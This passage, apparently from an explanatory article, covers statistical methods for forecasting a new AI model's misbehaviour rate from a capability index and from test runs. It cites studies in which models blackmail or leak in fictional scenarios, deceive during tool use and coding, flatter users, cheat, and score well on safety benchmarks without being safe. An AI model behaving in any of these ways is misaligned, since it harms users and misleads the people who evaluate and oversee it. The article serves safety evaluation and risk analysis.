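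logit(p) = a + b × index + u + v.

Here u is the family's distance from the line, and v is the model's distance from the rest of its family. This is a generalized linear mixed model, the type NIST proposes for benchmark scores. It avoids counting ten models from one developer as ten independent pieces of evidence. It also separates real differences between models from the noise of short tests.

Both terms can matter. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports simulated trading in which misalignment rates had a standard deviation of 10.0 percentage points between versions within the same model family and 2.2 points between family averages. Some of the variation between versions is probably noise, since one model sent only 21 messages.

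The analyst then runs the held-out family test on each family in turn. The errors should be smaller than if the analyst had predicted the other families' average, and the 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the held-out families. With 12 families, three or more would fall outside their intervals about 11% of the time even if the intervals were right, but four or more would do so less than 3% of the time.

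Mukherjee and colleagues show why this test is needed. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. Lines fitted to all five models had an R-squared of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects. When they predicted the rates for a model left out of the fit, the median R-squared fell to 0.67 for unsafe answers, though it stayed at 0.94 for flattery. They predicted each rate from the rate of the same misbehaviour on another subject, which ought to be a much better guide than general capability.

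### The line and the next model

A fitted line comes with two intervals. The confidence interval covers the average rate of all models with a given index value. The prediction interval covers the rate of one new model, which is what a risk analyst wants to know. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the standard errors for a simple regression on n independent points:

- **Confidence interval:** s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)
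- **Prediction interval:** s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

In both, s is the typical distance of the points from the line, x is the new model's index value and x̄ is the average index value. More data shrinks every term except the 1, which represents the new model's own scatter around the line. The confidence interval can therefore become very narrow while the prediction interval stays wide.

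Medical researchers meet the same problem when they pool trials of a treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials, whose results were close to one another, with 80 invented trials, whose results varied widely. Both sets give the same average effect with the same standard error. But a doctor could expect one more trial to give a result near that average only for the real treatment, because another trial of the invented one could give almost any result.

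The prediction interval also assumes what Higgins and colleagues call exchangeability. Before seeing the results, the analyst must have no reason to expect the new family to lie on a particular side of the line. If the analyst knows that the family's developer skipped safety training, the interval doesn't apply.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst has fitted such a line and found the following. All the numbers are invented.

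| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Slope | 0.05 logits per ECI point |
| Standard deviation of the index across families | 12 points |
| Unexplained standard deviation between families | 1.5 logits |
| Central estimate for the new model | 1% |

The unexplained part is not extravagant. The nine Gray Swan cheating rates given earlier have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits.

The index contributes a variance of (0.05 × 12)² = 0.36, and the unexplained differences contribute 1.5² = 2.25. The index therefore explains 0.36/2.61, or about 14%, of the variance in the logits. A model ten points higher on the index has 1.65 (e^0.5) times the odds of misbehaving, which would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.6%.

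The 90% prediction interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the central estimate. The logit of 1% is −4.60, and 1.645 × 1.5 is 2.47, so the interval runs from −7.06 to −2.13, or from about 0.09% to 10.6%. On 10,000 tasks, that is about 9 to 1,060 incidents.

If an analyst ignored the index and used the average of all the families, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.62 logits instead of 1.5. Using the index moves the central estimate but narrows the interval by only about 7%.

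The central estimate of 1% is a median, which is too low for calculating expected harm. The average is about 2.6%, because rates far above the median raise it more than rates far below the median lower it. The analyst should therefore expect about 260 incidents in 10,000 tasks, not 100.

Even this wide interval is calculated as if the line were known exactly. Suppose the analyst estimated it from 12 unrelated families with one model each, and the new model's index value is 15 points above their average. At that value, the confidence interval for the line would run from 0.3% to 3.5%, a factor of about 12. The prediction interval for the new model's rate would run from 0.05% to 17%, a factor of more than 300. An analyst who reported only the confidence interval would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about the new model's rate.

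With twelve model families, the analyst could not tell whether misbehaviour rises with capability, because the 95% interval for the slope would run from −0.03 to 0.13, which includes zero. The analyst would need about 26 unrelated families for a slope of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

For the 90% interval to span no more than a factor of ten in odds, the fit must leave an unexplained standard deviation of about 0.7 logits or less, because 2 × 1.645 times that standard deviation can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. At 0.7 logits, the interval around a 1% estimate would run from about 0.3% to 3.1%.

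R-squared is a poor measure of whether a fit meets this standard. If the families' index values were spread twice as widely, the same line would explain 39% of the variance, but the interval for the new model would be just as wide.

### What published studies have found

The closest published study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers 41 models from 12 developers. The researchers measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and counted how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the original 21 models, the rank correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.45, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Among 19 models added later, it was +0.07. The change could be due to chance, but an analyst who used only the first 21 models would have fitted a much steeper line between capability and behaviour.

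Developers still differed in safety after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. The developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in ranks on the blackmail and leaking test, and 57% on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, higher capability was not consistently linked to more or less safety. These results are rank correlations based on a narrow measure of capability, so they can't be used to predict a rate, but they suggest the family term in the regression would be large.

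Capability explained more in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), accounting for 43% of the variance between models in task alignment on one set of tasks and 50% on another. A component unrelated to capability explained 39% on both. Explaining half of the variance would still not be enough in the invented example, because it would leave an unexplained standard deviation of 1.14 logits and a 90% interval spanning a factor of about 43 in odds.

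The slope may also change sign between tasks. In *DecepEval* (2026), more capable models generally deceived less when using tools, but tended slightly towards more deception when coding. An analyst would need to fit a separate line for each task.

### Too few families

With five families instead of 12, the prediction interval in the example would run from 0.02% to 33%, even for a model in the middle of the data. A slope that changes a lot when the analyst drops one family is the warning sign. Wang and colleagues found similar instability in the correlation between two safety benchmarks, which was −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation with a magnitude of at least 0.5.

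The intervals become unreliable too. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated pooled medical studies. With seven studies that differed considerably, most methods for calculating a 95% interval covered only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average. One method averaged close to 95%, but only because many intervals that were much too wide offset a few that were much too narrow.

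More models from the same few developers won't solve this, because they provide little information about how developers differ. Extra capability dimensions make it worse, since each adds a slope to estimate from the same few families. The remedy is to test the new model directly. Testing an older model from its family also helps if versions within a family behave alike.

### Beyond the strongest tested model

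A new frontier model usually has a higher index value than any model in the data, and the prediction interval barely reflects the danger of extrapolating to it. With 12 families, the interval is only 23% wider at 30 points above the average index value than at the average, because the formula assumes the relationship stays linear. Penn State therefore limits the formula's use to values within the range of the data. If misbehaviour peaks at some level of capability and then falls, a line fitted below the peak will wrongly predict that it keeps rising.

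Related forecasts get worse the further they extrapolate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests several ways of estimating a new model's capability from records of its work. For all but one method, the errors grew as the new model was further above the strongest reference model.

An analyst can check for this failure by fitting the line without the strongest models and then testing it on them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses this design to predict how models will behave after further training. It fits its forecasts to 12 weaker models and tests those forecasts on the five models with the highest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the line overestimates risk for most of the held-out models, or underestimates it for most of them, the relationship between index score and risk is probably curved.

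The analyst can also use the errors to set a more realistic interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends repeating the exercise with many cut-offs and building the interval from the resulting prediction errors. This works only if the next step up resembles the earlier ones. When a model is far above the rest, or its developer has changed the training method, the analyst has to measure its rate directly.

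### A slope that comes from the calendar

Newer models tend to have both higher index values and more recent safety training, so the line can slope downwards even if capability has no effect. Predictions may look good for a while, because the next flagship model is both newer and more capable. They fail for a small new model whose index value matches last year's flagship, because the line gives it last year's rate despite its more recent safety training.

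To check for this, the analyst can add release date to the regression and see whether the slope on the index persists, but the estimate may be too imprecise to tell. If the index and the release date correlate at 0.9, including both makes the standard error of the slope about 2.3 times as large, and the example already needed 26 families without release date in the regression. Comparing large and small models that one developer released at about the same time is more informative, because their safety training is more likely to be similar. If no such pairs exist, the analyst can't separate the two causes and should rely on direct tests of the new model.

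### When developers train for the battery

The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* explains how optimising for a measure can break its link with what it was meant to represent. Careful training might make a model both safe and good at a safety benchmark, so the benchmark score is a useful sign of safety. But a developer might find a shortcut that raises the score without making the model safe. A capability index can fail in the same way if a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble the index's benchmarks.

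If a model does worse on new or private tests than its index value predicts, that is a sign that training for the battery has inflated the value. The effect on the risk estimate depends on the slope. If the index value is ten points too high, the predicted odds are off by a factor of 1.65 at a slope of 0.05, which is small compared with the other uncertainty, and by a factor of 7.4 at a slope of 0.2. If predicted risk falls as the index rises, the inflated value makes the model look safer than it is.

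An index built from tasks close to the hazard, preferably private ones, reduces the problem. For a risk that depends on hacking skill, the analyst would use a cybersecurity index. Such an index also helps when a developer has really improved one skill and left the others unchanged.

Another option is to use several capability dimensions. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a statistical model with four skills and a separate starting level for each family to benchmark scores from 285 models. Nearly all of their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score. But their data covered 170 families and included smaller models from the test families. An analyst with misbehaviour rates from a dozen families could not estimate a slope for each of the four skills with any confidence.

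### Starting with the index and adding tests

The index can still provide a starting estimate, which tests of the new model then revise. In Bayesian terms, the prediction interval describes the prior. Suppose the new model from the example completes 500 independent test runs without an incident. If x is the logit of its true rate p, the revised distribution is proportional to

exp(−(x + 4.60)²/(2 × 1.5²)) × (1 − p)^500.

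The left-hand factor is the prior from the regression, and the right-hand factor is the chance of seeing no incidents in 500 runs. No simple formula gives the answer, but a computer can evaluate the product at closely spaced values of x, scale the results to add up to 1, and read off the percentiles. The table compares the result with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the uniform prior a common choice in safety work.

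| Starting point | Test result | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | None | 1.0% | 0.09% to 10.6% |
| Index | 0 incidents in 20 runs | 0.6% | 0.07% to 4.1% |
| Uniform prior | 0 incidents in 20 runs | 3.2% | 0.24% to 13.3% |
| Index | 0 incidents in 500 runs | 0.14% | 0.025% to 0.50% |
| Uniform prior | 0 incidents in 500 runs | 0.14% | 0.01% to 0.60% |

The 500 clean runs cut the median from 1% to 0.14% and the average rate from 2.6% to 0.18%. By then the index hardly matters, because the uniform prior gives the same median and a similar upper limit, but after only 20 runs it still makes a large difference. The index is therefore most useful in the first days after a release, or for behaviours too expensive to test often.

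A single incident in the 500 runs would raise the median to about 0.27%, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.76%.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker method to predict how AI systems will score on benchmarks. The method takes an average rate m from earlier results, gives it the weight of two observations, and estimates the new rate as (2m + s)/(2 + n) after s positive outcomes in n trials. On 79 combinations of system and benchmark, setting m from earlier results did no better overall than setting it to 50%.

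This shortcut is risky for rare behaviours. With the example's average rate of 2.6% and no incidents in 500 runs, it gives about 0.01%, less than a tenth of the 0.18% from the full calculation. This happens because a prior worth two observations puts most of its probability on rates that are almost exactly zero when its average is close to zero. Ergun and colleagues worked with success rates that averaged about 51%, where this problem doesn't arise.

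The calculation also assumes that the 500 runs are independent. If they consist of 25 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and outcomes within a scenario correlate at 0.3, they carry roughly as much information as 75 independent runs. Without the index, 75 independent runs with no misbehavior are consistent with a true rate as high as about 4%. The analyst can't estimate the correlation from runs with no misbehavior, so the estimate has to come from models that did misbehave.

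Clean runs are weak evidence about very rare failures, however many scenarios they cover. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of passing 500 runs, and one that fails once in 20,000 has a 98% chance, so a clean record barely helps to tell them apart. A reproducible failure is more informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that it settles whether the harmful behaviour is possible, which no clean record can do.

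Rare failures also take many runs to measure directly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that, for the same relative precision, the number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Measuring a rate of 0.01% as precisely as a rate of 1% therefore takes 100 times as many runs. The paper proposes making the failure artificially common, measuring that higher rate and working back to the ordinary one. Without such a method, the lower end of the estimate comes mostly from the prior. In the table, after 500 runs without a failure, the lower end is 0.025% with the index and 0.01% without it, and the tests can't show which is closer to the truth.
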